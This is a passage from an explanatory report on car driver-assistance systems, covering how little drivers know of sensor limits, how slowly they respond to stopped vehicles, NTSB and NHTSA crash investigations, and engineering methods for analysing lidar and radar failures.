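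Fog is an easier case because drivers can see it. It also makes driving harder for them, which encourages caution even in drivers who have never opened the manual. But fog's effect on the car depends on whether the car relies on lidar or radar, and few buyers learn this from the seller. In Mason and colleagues' study of people who bought cars with adaptive cruise control, only 24% of those who bought new and 17% of those who bought used said the seller had mentioned the sensors at all.

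Drivers can only partly predict sensor failures caused by ice. They know that it is freezing, but they may not know where the sensor is or that ice can block it.

### Manuals, salespeople and names

About half of buyers whose car had both adaptive cruise control and a manual read what the manual said about the system (51% for new cars, 48% for used ones). If the manual were the only source of knowledge, and every reader remembered the warning and acted on it, drivers would take over in about half of the dangerous situations. In the invented fog example, that would leave more than half of the errors. Drivers also can't learn from a manual what it omits, and the 2022 Mach-E's manual omitted Ford's rule about stationary vehicles.

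Sellers talk more about what the system does than about what it can't do. Only 12% of new-car buyers and 6% of used-car buyers recalled the seller explaining when adaptive cruise control may not work as expected. Some were recalling a conversation from five years earlier, so the true figures may be higher. But McDonald and colleagues cite a study that didn't depend on buyers' memories, in which researchers posed as customers at 18 American dealerships. Only six salespeople explained the safety systems thoroughly, and two gave wrong information about something critical to safety.

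Car renters are worse off. Of the renters who knew their car had adaptive cruise control, 78% used it, but only 19% said anyone had mentioned it to them, usually briefly. About 9% read about it in the manual.

Even drivers who never read the manual see a system's name, which can mislead them about what the system can do. In 2019 the IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five partial automation systems, giving only their names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Yet the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving was Super Cruise. The names thus led some people to overestimate a system and others to underestimate one, though the survey measured opinions rather than behaviour in a car.

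### Tutorials and experience

Many more drivers say they want to learn about these systems than do so when given the chance. In the survey by Mason and colleagues, 88% were interested in learning about a new car's systems when buying it, and nearly half of those said they would spend more than 15 minutes on it. At the end of the survey, 3,582 people were offered a link to a tutorial that took about five minutes to read. Only 397 opened it, and 156 (4% of those offered it) looked at any of the information. People weren't paid to read the tutorial, and it came after a long questionnaire, so buyers collecting a new car might be more willing.

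Making drivers more aware of the gaps in their understanding might motivate them to learn, and DeGuzman recommends training that does this. Mason and colleagues had tried something similar by telling a quarter of the participants their test scores along with the link to the tutorial. Only 6% of these people opened it, compared with 14% of those who received a neutral message. Perhaps a score of 10 out of 16 sounds good enough to someone who doesn't know that guessing gives about 8. Of the people who took a follow-up test, 57 had looked at the tutorial, too few to measure whether it had taught them anything.

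Most owners rely on experience instead. Buyers said that driving with the systems had contributed most to their understanding. AAA (2022) followed new owners who were unfamiliar with adaptive cruise control and found that many understood its limits better after six months, though they did not catch up with a comparison group. But experience is a poor way to learn about rare failures. Only about one buyer in seven in the 2025 survey reported that adaptive cruise control had ever behaved unexpectedly.

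Practice in a simulator or on a test track could fill this gap, because an instructor can stage rare failures safely. The drivers in Chemnitz who had heard nothing about the problems became more careful in those situations after experiencing the problems themselves. It is less clear how long this effect lasts, since all three of their drives took place within six weeks.

UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of partial automation systems to give drivers clear, free and easily accessible information about how to use the system and what its limits are. It also forbids them to mislead customers about what the system can do. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so the rule would not have covered the American Fords and Teslas in the crashes described earlier. Even where the rule applies, the information helps only the drivers who look at it, and an online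 tutorial that meets every requirement may reach as few people as the one in the Iowa survey.

### Should drivers need to know?

The limits are not too difficult to understand. A short video improved drivers' knowledge, and a correct description was enough to make the Chemnitz drivers careful in the right places. But few drivers receive such instruction, and they forget the parts they never use.

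Teaching drivers more of the limits may not solve this. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) argues that training drivers on limitations may not be practical, and that studies disagree about how much knowing the limits changes drivers' trust and reliance. The list of limits is long and differs between cars, and a software update can make part of it out of date. People who rent or borrow the car would also need to learn it.

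A simpler lesson would be to watch the road at all times, whatever the system does. Drivers who did this would not need to know where the system fails, and it would hardly matter to them whether its failures were predictable. But many don't manage it. In the survey by McDonald and colleagues, 29% of owners of adaptive cruise control felt comfortable, at least occasionally, doing other things while it was on.

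The car could also remind drivers of the system's limits, and Beggiato suggests doing this periodically on the dashboard display. His experiments are good evidence that drivers need reminders, but he didn't test whether they work, and drivers may learn to ignore a message that appears too often. A reminder would be most useful when the limit starts to apply. A car with Ford's rule always measures its speed, so it could warn the driver on passing the threshold that the cruise control will no longer slow down for stationary vehicles.

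What we can fairly expect of drivers therefore depends on the failure. It is reasonable to expect them to be careful in fog, because they can see it and have reason to slow down anyway. It is much less reasonable to expect them to remember a speed threshold they have never seen take effect, or to guess whether the radar detected the car ahead while it was moving. The manufacturer knows the threshold and the car's software has the radar's record, so a design that relies on the driver's memory to handle this failure is largely at fault, even if the manual mentions it.

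## Does knowing the limits help drivers to respond in time?

To prevent a crash, a driver who knows that the car may miss a stopped vehicle must still recognise such a vehicle ahead, then brake or steer before reaching it. Manuals and training directly improve only the driver's knowledge of the car's limits.

A driver who has never read the manual can still see a stopped lorry and brake. Knowing the sensors' limits should change what the driver expects the car to do, and therefore how long the driver waits before acting.

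### How long a driver has

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph or 108 km/h) needs about 46 metres to stop if the driver brakes at 1 g, roughly the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. An alert but surprised driver typically takes about 1.5 seconds to start braking. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds, to cover nearly all drivers. The table shows what happens when a driver first sees a stopped car from each of three distances.

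| Distance to the stopped car | Time to impact without braking | Time left before full braking must begin | Impact speed if braking begins after 1.5 s | Impact speed if braking begins after 2.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 m | 5.0 s | 3.5 s | None, the car stops | None, the car stops |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 1.8 s | None, the car stops | 45 mph (73 km/h) |
| 60 m | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 55 mph (89 km/h) | 67 mph (108 km/h) |

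These figures are optimistic, because many people don't brake that hard. At 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes 75 metres. A driver who first sees the car at 60 metres cannot stop before reaching it, and one who sees it at 100 metres has 0.8 seconds to start braking.

Steering is sometimes quicker than braking. A hard swerve moves the car two metres sideways in roughly 0.9 seconds, during which it travels 27 metres. A driver 60 metres from the obstacle therefore has about 1.1 seconds to decide, instead of half a second. This works only if the next lane is free. In Culver City and in both BlueCruise crashes, the vehicle ahead swerved around the obstacle, revealing it to the car behind.

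The short distances in the table are common when one car follows another. With a gap of one second, the follower is 30 metres behind the leader. If the leader swerves 40 metres before the stopped vehicle, the follower has 70 metres left when that vehicle comes into view.

Now suppose the driver expects the car to brake and waits to see whether it does. At this speed, emergency braking that works perfectly has to start about 52 metres from the obstacle. A driver who sees the car pass that point without braking has 0.2 seconds left to respond in time. Even an alert driver therefore can't supervise emergency braking by waiting for it to fail. The driver has to act before the system would, which requires a reason to doubt that the car will brake.

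### Drivers who watched and crashed anyway

In a 1995 driving simulator study by Lena Nilsson of VTI, the Swedish road research institute, drivers using adaptive cruise control ran into a stationary queue more often than drivers who controlled their own speed. Hardly any car had adaptive cruise control at the time. The drivers using it had no higher workload, so tiredness or overload could not easily explain the difference. Nilsson attributed it to what the drivers expected the cruise control to do.

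Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and his colleagues tested the same idea in real cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The automation was highly reliable, but the drivers had to supervise it. They received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders when their supervision lapsed. After 30 minutes, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

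The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. With only 76 people, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%, but even 19% would be alarming for drivers who knew the limits and could see the obstacle. Victor and his colleagues concluded that an engaged driver must understand that action is needed, and that looking in the right direction doesn't guarantee this understanding.

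The percentage means that q, the share of dangerous encounters in which the driver takes over, can be at most 0.72 under these conditions. In the invented fog example, a fall in q from 1 to 0.72 would raise the errors from 11 to about 36 per 100,000 encounters, even though the system would be just as predictable.

A general theory of the brain may explain why a driver can look straight at a stationary car and not brake. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies this theory to driving. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to keep its prediction errors small. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly for every obstacle so far predicts that it will do so again. A stopped car in the lane fits that prediction until the moment when braking should have started. The first sign of a problem is that the driver's own car doesn't slow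 down, and by then most of the time in the table has passed. The theory fits the test-track result, though it would also have fitted several other results.

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) looked more closely at the same kind of event in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, with what seem to be the same 76 drivers. They timed when each driver looked surprised, grasped the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were later at every stage, and a few hit the object without having put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep hold of the wheel did not affect their response. Drivers who had trusted the car to avoid the object responded later than the others or not at all, and all those who crashed were in this group.

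That last finding needs some care because the drivers reported only after the event how far they had trusted the car to handle the object. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag has a reason to say they expected the car to deal with it. But the timing data don't depend on memory, and they fit the account.

Drivers on a test track may respond less or more readily than they would on the road. They may reasonably assume that no researcher would let them come to harm, and hitting a garbage bag may not seem worth a violent swerve. But half an hour also gives them little time to build up trust in the system. An owner who has used it every day for six months, like the driver in Culver City, has seen it succeed far more often.

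A more recent simulator study supports the distinction between looking and acting, since automation seems to have delayed drivers' responses to hazards far more than their first glances at them. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with supervising partial automation, by day and after dark. When a hazard developed, people supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers responded before the hazard became acute. The study found only an isolated difference in how soon people first looked at a hazard, which the researchers suspect was due to chance.

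These experiments do not contradict each other on the main point, but the share of drivers who fail varies. Five of ten drivers crashed in the simulator study by Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka described earlier, compared with 28% on the Volvo track. The rate depends on how suddenly the obstacle appears and what the drivers have experienced before, so neither figure can be assumed to hold on real roads.

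### Trust that matches what the system can do

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the best-known account of why drivers rely on automation too much or too little. It defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences how much people rely on a system, but so do workload and habit.

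Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches the system's real capability, rather than treating more trust as better. They separate three aspects of the match. Calibration is whether the overall level of trust is right. A driver can overtrust a poor system, or distrust a good one and refuse to use it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether the driver trusts a particular function at a particular time or the car as a whole.

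Ford's cruise control shows why the overall level of trust isn't enough. A driver with well-resolved trust would rely on it heavily when following moving traffic, cautiously when approaching a stationary vehicle at moderate speed, and not at all when approaching one at high speed. A driver with a single opinion of the car, such as "very good", may be right for 99.9% of the journey but have no warning about the rest.

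Long spells without failure undermine this kind of fine-grained trust, even though predictable failures should make it possible. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 with a simulated cockpit task. People did two jobs by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch the faults that the system missed. They caught far fewer when its reliability stayed constant than when it rose and fell. They did well when watching the gauges was their only job. A driver who only supervises may therefore cope, but one who also reads messages is in the situation where people monitored poorly. Muir and Moray's operators in the milk plant likewise monitored the automation less the more they trusted it.

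Everyday driving reinforces the habit of looking away. Suppose a system misses a stopped vehicle once every 50,000 km and its driver looks away a tenth of the time (the numbers are invented). On average, the driver will be looking away during a miss once every 500,000 km, or once in 25 years at 20,000 km a year. The rest of the time, looking away causes no trouble, so the driver comes to believe it is safe.

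Users describe the same process. One user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* would forget to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. Raffi Krikorian, who once led Uber's work on self-driving cars, wrote an essay after his Tesla crashed in self-driving mode. He wrote that a machine that works almost perfectly is "where the danger lies," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*.

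### When advance knowledge does help

Telling drivers about the limits may still help them respond in time. At least 28% of the instructed drivers on the Volvo track crashed, but most did not, and the result cannot show how many would have crashed without instruction.

The clearest experiment on this is *Introduction matters* (2018) by Körber, Baseler and Bengler. Forty people drove for 17 minutes in a simulator with a Level 3 system, after an introduction that either promoted or lowered their trust in it. In one critical situation during the drive, they had to take over to avoid a collision. The trust-promoted group took control 1.15 seconds later on average than the trust-lowered group. Six people in the trust-promoted group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did.

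At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 35 metres in 1.15 seconds, and that distance decides the outcome in most rows of the table above. A few minutes of information beforehand can therefore change whether people crash. However, the experiment tested the tone of the introduction more than knowledge of a specific limit. The critical event also came soon after the introduction, whereas drivers on the road have had weeks or months to forget what they learned.

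The drivers in Chemnitz who had a correct description of their cruise control also cut back on a side task when a known problem was likely, which freed their attention before the problem arrived. This is the best use of advance knowledge because it doesn't depend on a quick reaction. Drivers have time to prepare this way for fog, a tunnel or a construction site, but not for a stopped car revealed by a swerving lorry. In that case, knowing the limit helps only if the driver reacts within a second or two or always leaves a longer gap.

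Knowing the limits helps when a cue comes well before the danger and the driver has heard the warning recently. It helps least when the first cue is the obstacle itself and the car has just driven faultlessly for half an hour. These differences may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments. Victor and his colleagues concluded that automation should either not depend on the driver or leave the driver in no doubt that they must take an active part.

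### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's 2026 report covers two crashes eight days apart in early 2024. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E driving at night in hands-free mode hit a vehicle already stopped in its lane.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford was in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 70 mph. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the same lane. A Chevrolet between them changed lanes quickly to the right and missed the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at a recorded 74.7 mph (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver, who was impaired by alcohol. That may be why the Honda had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

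At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, the Ford was in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph. A Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius had stopped in that lane, one behind the other. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them and hit the barriers further on. The Ford ran into the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

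According to the recorded data, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact in either crash. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries. The NTSB concluded that each driver had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it.

Their reasons for not doing so differed. The man in San Antonio was using the car's infotainment system, probably for navigation. The monitoring data show that he repeatedly looked away from the road, and his glances back were too short for him to detect the Honda. The NTSB ruled out intoxication and his experience with the car as factors.

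The woman in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was probably using her phone while driving about 27 mph over the speed limit. The NTSB included this combination, along with her overreliance on the automation, in its probable cause finding. Her crash is therefore a poor test of whether knowing the system's limits helps drivers. Someone in that condition might well have crashed in a car with no automation, and a warning in the manual probably wouldn't have prevented it.

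Speed itself also limited her time to respond. If she could have seen the Elantra from 100 metres, she would have had 1.4 seconds to begin full braking at 72.4 mph and almost four seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB also found that at the speed limit, the Ford's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe.

The NTSB ruled out the mechanical condition of both Fords as a factor, and Ford would not have expected the emergency braking to respond in such conditions. The braking system was therefore working but outside its capabilities, and the person who was supposed to cover for it failed to do so.

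A camera on the steering column was meant to keep the driver attentive. According to the NTSB, the system treated a driver as distracted after they had looked away from the road for more than five seconds without a break. At 74.7 mph, the car travels 167 metres in that time. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for four and a half seconds and then glanced up for half a second could spend 90% of the time looking elsewhere and never receive an alert. The camera also couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without setting off an alert.

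In terms of the three steps, both drivers failed before recognition began because they were not looking, so it is hard to argue that the sentence missing from Ford's manual directly caused these crashes. Its absence might have caused them indirectly, if knowing the rule would have made the drivers less willing to look away, but that cannot be determined from the investigations.

The NTSB criticised the design of the system as well as the drivers. It objected that drivers could switch off emergency braking, use BlueCruise hands-free in work zones with lower speed limits, and set Ford's speed-limiting cruise control as much as 20 mph above the limit or leave it off. It found that Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

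It made six new recommendations. Three concern Ford or the driver monitoring that it and others supply:

- Ford should change its monitoring so that it adds up short distractions over a longer period, tells a phone from the road, and gives alerts sooner and through more than one sense.
- Ford should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.
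- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse in all new cars with partial automation.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require these cars to record data about their automation and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can do. Separately, it repeated an earlier recommendation that new cars be able to detect impaired drivers.

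The NTSB assumes that drivers will keep looking away, so its remedies are meant to shorten the time they spend doing so. Hardly any of these remedies rely on teaching drivers where the sensors fail.

### openpilot and the earlier Autopilot crashes

A much smaller company, Comma.ai, is now under investigation over stopped vehicles. It sells a device with cameras that owners attach to the windscreen of an ordinary car. Its open-source software, openpilot, uses the car's own controls to steer and, in many models, to accelerate and brake.

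NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026, covering about 30,000 devices. The agency's document, quoted in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026), lists five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. The agency confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes" and wrote that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles."

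One fatal crash appears to match an accident in Louisiana in February 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) that a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty, fully marked police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers.

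As in Culver City, there was already a correct, published warning about the limit. Comma.ai's website says that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect cruise control performance, that openpilot deliberately restricts how hard it can brake, and that drivers must be ready to take over immediately. NHTSA's document presents such warnings alongside the company's advertising, including the promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have."

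NHTSA has only opened an investigation and has not found a defect. It may be hard to tell which system failed. In some cars, openpilot only keeps the car in its lane while the factory's cruise control does the braking, as the Chinese magazine 汽车商业评论 explains in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). The device may also be powered on without controlling the car. The five crashes could therefore include misses by openpilot's cameras and by a carmaker's own radar.

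In August 2021 NHTSA began to investigate crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside or in the lane. Most happened after dark, at scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. In 2022 the agency reported that, where it had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for eight seconds on average before impact. It had more detailed data for 11 of the crashes, and in those no driver tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before impact. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 240 metres in eight seconds, far more than the longest distance in the table, so these drivers had enough time to respond.

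When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it had identified 467 crashes of many kinds involving Autopilot, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Tesla had recalled nearly all its cars in the US in December 2023 for a software update to strengthen driver monitoring. Crashes continued, so NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate. It is also investigating how Tesla's newer system copes with poor visibility. The NHTSA document on that investigation concerns the car's failure to detect its own degraded state.

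### The interventions that nobody counts

All these investigations start from crashes, which are by definition cases where the driver did not respond in time. Nobody files a report when a driver notices the stopped car and brakes in time.

In a hypothetical example, one system misses 10,000 stopped vehicles in a year and its drivers catch 99% of the misses. Another misses 100,000 and its drivers catch 99.9%. Each system has 100 crashes, so their crash records don't show that the first has better sensors and the second has far more attentive drivers.

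NHTSA's main source of data is a standing order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. For partial automation, the order covers crashes in which the system was engaged at the time or within the previous 30 seconds, according to a Federal Register notice. The order doesn't require individual drivers to report anything, and a successful takeover produces no crash for companies to report.

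Even the crash records are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia one after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. Companies with better connections to their cars will report more crashes, so comparing totals can make the manufacturer that monitors its cars most closely look less safe.

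The reports don't show what drivers knew, either. Investigators can sometimes ask, as the NTSB did in Culver City, but they are asking someone who has just crashed and may face a lawsuit. Without the same information about drivers who avoided a crash, it is impossible to tell whether drivers who knew the limit did better.

The 2,004 reports without a crash in NHTSA's Ford investigation come closest to filling the gap. Some of those drivers described braking hard when the cruise control did not, which shows that drivers do intervene. But the reports come from people who were annoyed or frightened enough to complain, so they would miss drivers who brake early, before noticing that anything is wrong.

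Manufacturers could directly count how often drivers intervene. A connected car can record that its driver braked hard while the automation was on and a stationary vehicle was ahead. The NTSB's proposed recording rule would not produce such a count, because it would extend the rules for event data recorders, which save data when a crash or similar event occurs.

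## How do engineers use what they know about sensor failures?

Few drivers will remember the conditions in which a sensor fails, so engineers have to do most of the planning for those failures. They can prepare for fog before a customer drives into it, but only if someone has identified fog as a problem. A car that relies on lidar and enters fog at 62 mph is a good test case because the physics is well understood.

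### Putting the hazard on a list

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers record how each component can fail, what the failure does to the car and how anyone would notice. One entry for a lidar is that the laser's light weakens with age, which shortens the sensor's range. Fog also shortens the range, but it isn't a component, so a team that works strictly through the parts can miss it.

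A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from short prompts called guidewords. Chemical engineers devised the method for pipework. They combined a quantity such as pressure with "more", "less" or "no", then asked what could cause that deviation and what would follow. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the guidewords to vehicles that sense their surroundings. In their version, "no" means the system misses a relevant object, and "as well as" means it reports one that isn't there.

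They also added "intermittent", for objects that appear and disappear. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software repeatedly reclassified her in the seconds before impact and discarded the record of her movement each time.

Molloy and McDermid enter the results in a table. With the lidar ranges calculated earlier, an entry for fog could look like this:

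| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Function | Braking for obstacles |
| Parameter | Distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Guideword | Late |
| Deviation | The lidar first detects a stopped car at 38 m instead of 120 m |
| Hazard | The car cannot stop in time |
| Situation | Motorway, 62 mph, visibility of 100 m |
| Consequence | Rear-end collision |
| Cause | Droplets scatter the laser light |
| Derived safety requirement | The car must be able to stop within the lidar's current range |

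The same fog also belongs in other rows of the table. Under "as well as", false points near the car make it brake unnecessarily. Under "intermittent", the vehicle ahead disappears from the sensor data and reappears as patches of fog drift past. The guidewords are only prompts, though, so a team that has never thought about spray may still leave it out of the "cause" column.

In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues applied HAZOP to a complete lidar. They divided the path of the light into places, from the laser through the scene to the receiver. Five experts then combined the properties of each place with the guidewords and identified 136 hazards. They worked from an existing list for stereo cameras, so each lidar hazard is linked to a camera hazard. For example, combining the guideword "no" with the property "reflectance" gives a very dark object, which has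 no visible texture for the camera and returns no echo to the lidar.

Entries in such a list are hypotheses, and the researchers tested some of them in a laboratory with a low-cost car lidar. The lidar measured through a glass jug and placed the points an average of 1.7 metres too far away. Infrared lamps had no noticeable effect when they lit the target, but left gaps in the data when they shone at the sensor. The manual gave a minimum working distance of 1 metre, but the researchers found distortions on a flat surface at distances of up to 2.2 metres.

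### An ageing laser and a bank of fog

An ageing laser and fog both shorten a lidar's range, but they fall under different standards. Under ISO 26262, which covers the laser, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The rating sets the hardware's maximum failure rate. For the most demanding class, the target is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. A better laser or a self-test can help meet that target, but neither helps much in fog.

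Fog falls under ISO 21448. The standard, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2022), also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. This seems to include overreliance, but ISO excludes deliberate abuse of a system.

Some failures fall under both standards. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a worn lidar scanner in fog, which produces shifting blind spots that are hard to tell from ordinary changes in the scene. If one team handles broken parts and another handles weather, each could leave this case to the other.

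ISO 21448 is based on a causal chain, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) sets out for a system that plans a car's path. A triggering condition exposes a weakness, the weakness leads to dangerous behaviour, and the behaviour causes harm only in combination with the surrounding traffic. In this case, fog shortens the lidar's range, the car keeps going at 62 mph, and a lorry is standing in the lane. Engineers can break the chain with a different sensor, a lower speed or a ban on driving in fog.

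Engineers need to find every weakness that a triggering condition exposes. In *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Patel and Jung (2025) analysed a lidar-equipped car on a country road with patches of fog and found two weaknesses: the sensor's performance degrades, and the detection software has had too little training data from fog and rain. A better lidar would fix only the first. They also list the wet road as a triggering condition, because it lengthens the braking distance.

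### Finding the scenarios that nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Fog on a straight motorway, for example, is a known hazardous scenario. Engineers who follow the standard try to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they must evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing for the unknown ones.

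Engineers can turn unknown scenarios into known ones by deliberately searching for them. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* describes how researchers repeatedly altered traffic scenes in simulated fog, with a visibility of 30 metres, to uncover new failures. They had found that slopes change where the false points appear and make detection even worse. An engineer who had listed only "fog" as a scenario can now add "fog on a hill" and test it.

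To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million hours, a fleet has to drive about three million hours without one. If 1% of that time is foggy, only 30,000 hours test the cars in fog. Good results in clear weather may not carry over to fog, so *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a lidar detector that meets its target under one condition also meets it under another.

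Engineers keep searching for unknown scenarios after the cars go on sale. The standard's chapter on the operation phase has sections on what to observe and on how to evaluate and resolve issues. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so engineers can only watch whether surprises become rarer. A software update or a new city can bring new ones. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

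### What injected faults can establish

Engineers don't have to wait for fog, because they can add its effects to recordings made in clear weather. The 2026 toolkit from Possenti and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, contains 94 routines for this kind of fault injection. They sort the faults by cause:

| Cause | Example | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
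| Hardware | A laser loses power | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environment | Fog, or dirt on the window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a sensor | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensor software | The sensor delivers old data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Several causes together | A worn scanner in fog | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the faults come in four levels of severity. The toolkit labels every frame it alters, so engineers can measure how often and how quickly the car's software detects a fault. Software that carries on as normal when the point cloud is empty has a defect, even if real lidars rarely go blank.

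Passing such a test proves much less. The fog routine dims the echoes by the factor exp(−2aR) and discards any from beyond the visibility distance, which is 100 metres when the extinction coefficient is 0.039 per metre. By the earlier calculation, a real scanner with a clear-air range of 120 metres would detect even pale surfaces only out to about 33 metres in that fog. Software that recognises a car at 60 metres in the altered recording may therefore have used points that a real sensor would not have delivered. Possenti and colleagues state that they use this cut-off distance only to set the severity, not to model range.

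Fault injection also can't show how often a fault occurs, because the experimenter sets the frequency. The researchers created the combined faults by pairing single ones, rather than using recorded failures, and have not calibrated the severity levels against degraded sensors. They advise treating the results as evidence of how sensitive the software is to a fault, not as safety figures.

### What a lidar is certain to detect

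A proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Ayoosh Bansal, Kim and colleagues produced one for Depth Clustering, an obstacle detector that uses geometry instead of a neural network. They call the result a detectability model because it specifies which obstacles the software will detect at a given distance.

Depth Clustering works through the lidar's beams from the lowest upwards. It assumes the lowest point is on the road and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold, 10 degrees in this study, the software assigns the upper point to an obstacle.

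The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range returns a usable echo.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For the roof-mounted lidar in the study, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres.

Given these assumptions, the software always detects an upright obstacle that two beams hit, because one point lies directly above the other. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the line from the last road point up to it must be steeper than 10 degrees for the software to detect it. The lidar had 64 beams spread over 20 degrees, so neighbouring beams were about 40 centimetres apart at 75 metres. The minimum detectable height was therefore below half a metre everywhere within that distance. Other versions of the proof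 allow for sloping roads, tilted surfaces, measurement noise and vehicles whose bodywork starts well above the ground.

An engineer can turn this bound into a speed limit. A car travelling at about 80 mph can stop within 75 metres if it brakes at 1 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds. On a dry road in clear air, it could therefore stop for any obstacle at least half a metre high that meets the assumptions.

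The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit, counted frame by frame. An automatic check passed 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. They attributed 153 of the failed checks to labels that didn't fit the object and ten to a vehicle that the software had detected but split in two. The result supports the proof, but the researchers who wrote the proof also judged the doubtful cases, and many of the obstacles must be the same vehicles in successive frames.

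The bound covers only missed obstacles. Software that reported an obstacle everywhere would satisfy it, and the researchers left false alarms to later work. Glass, very dark surfaces, rain and dust can violate the first assumption.

Fog can also break an assumption of the proof, so the proof guarantees nothing for a car in fog. Engineers can still use the proof to decide what to monitor. On a flat road, the lidar's lowest beams should hit the surface at known distances, so missing road points would be a warning that the guarantee no longer holds. A wet road could also cause missing points, which would be useful to detect too.

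### The arithmetic of a second channel

Engineers can also cope with a lidar that loses range by adding sensors that don't. If two sensing channels each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 cases, and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases (10,000 × 10,000).

If 1% of each channel's misses come from a common-cause failure, one event that disables both channels, such events alone make both miss in 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, cases. Independent misses add almost nothing. If the share is 10%, both miss in one in 100,000 cases, so adding the second channel reduces misses only tenfold.

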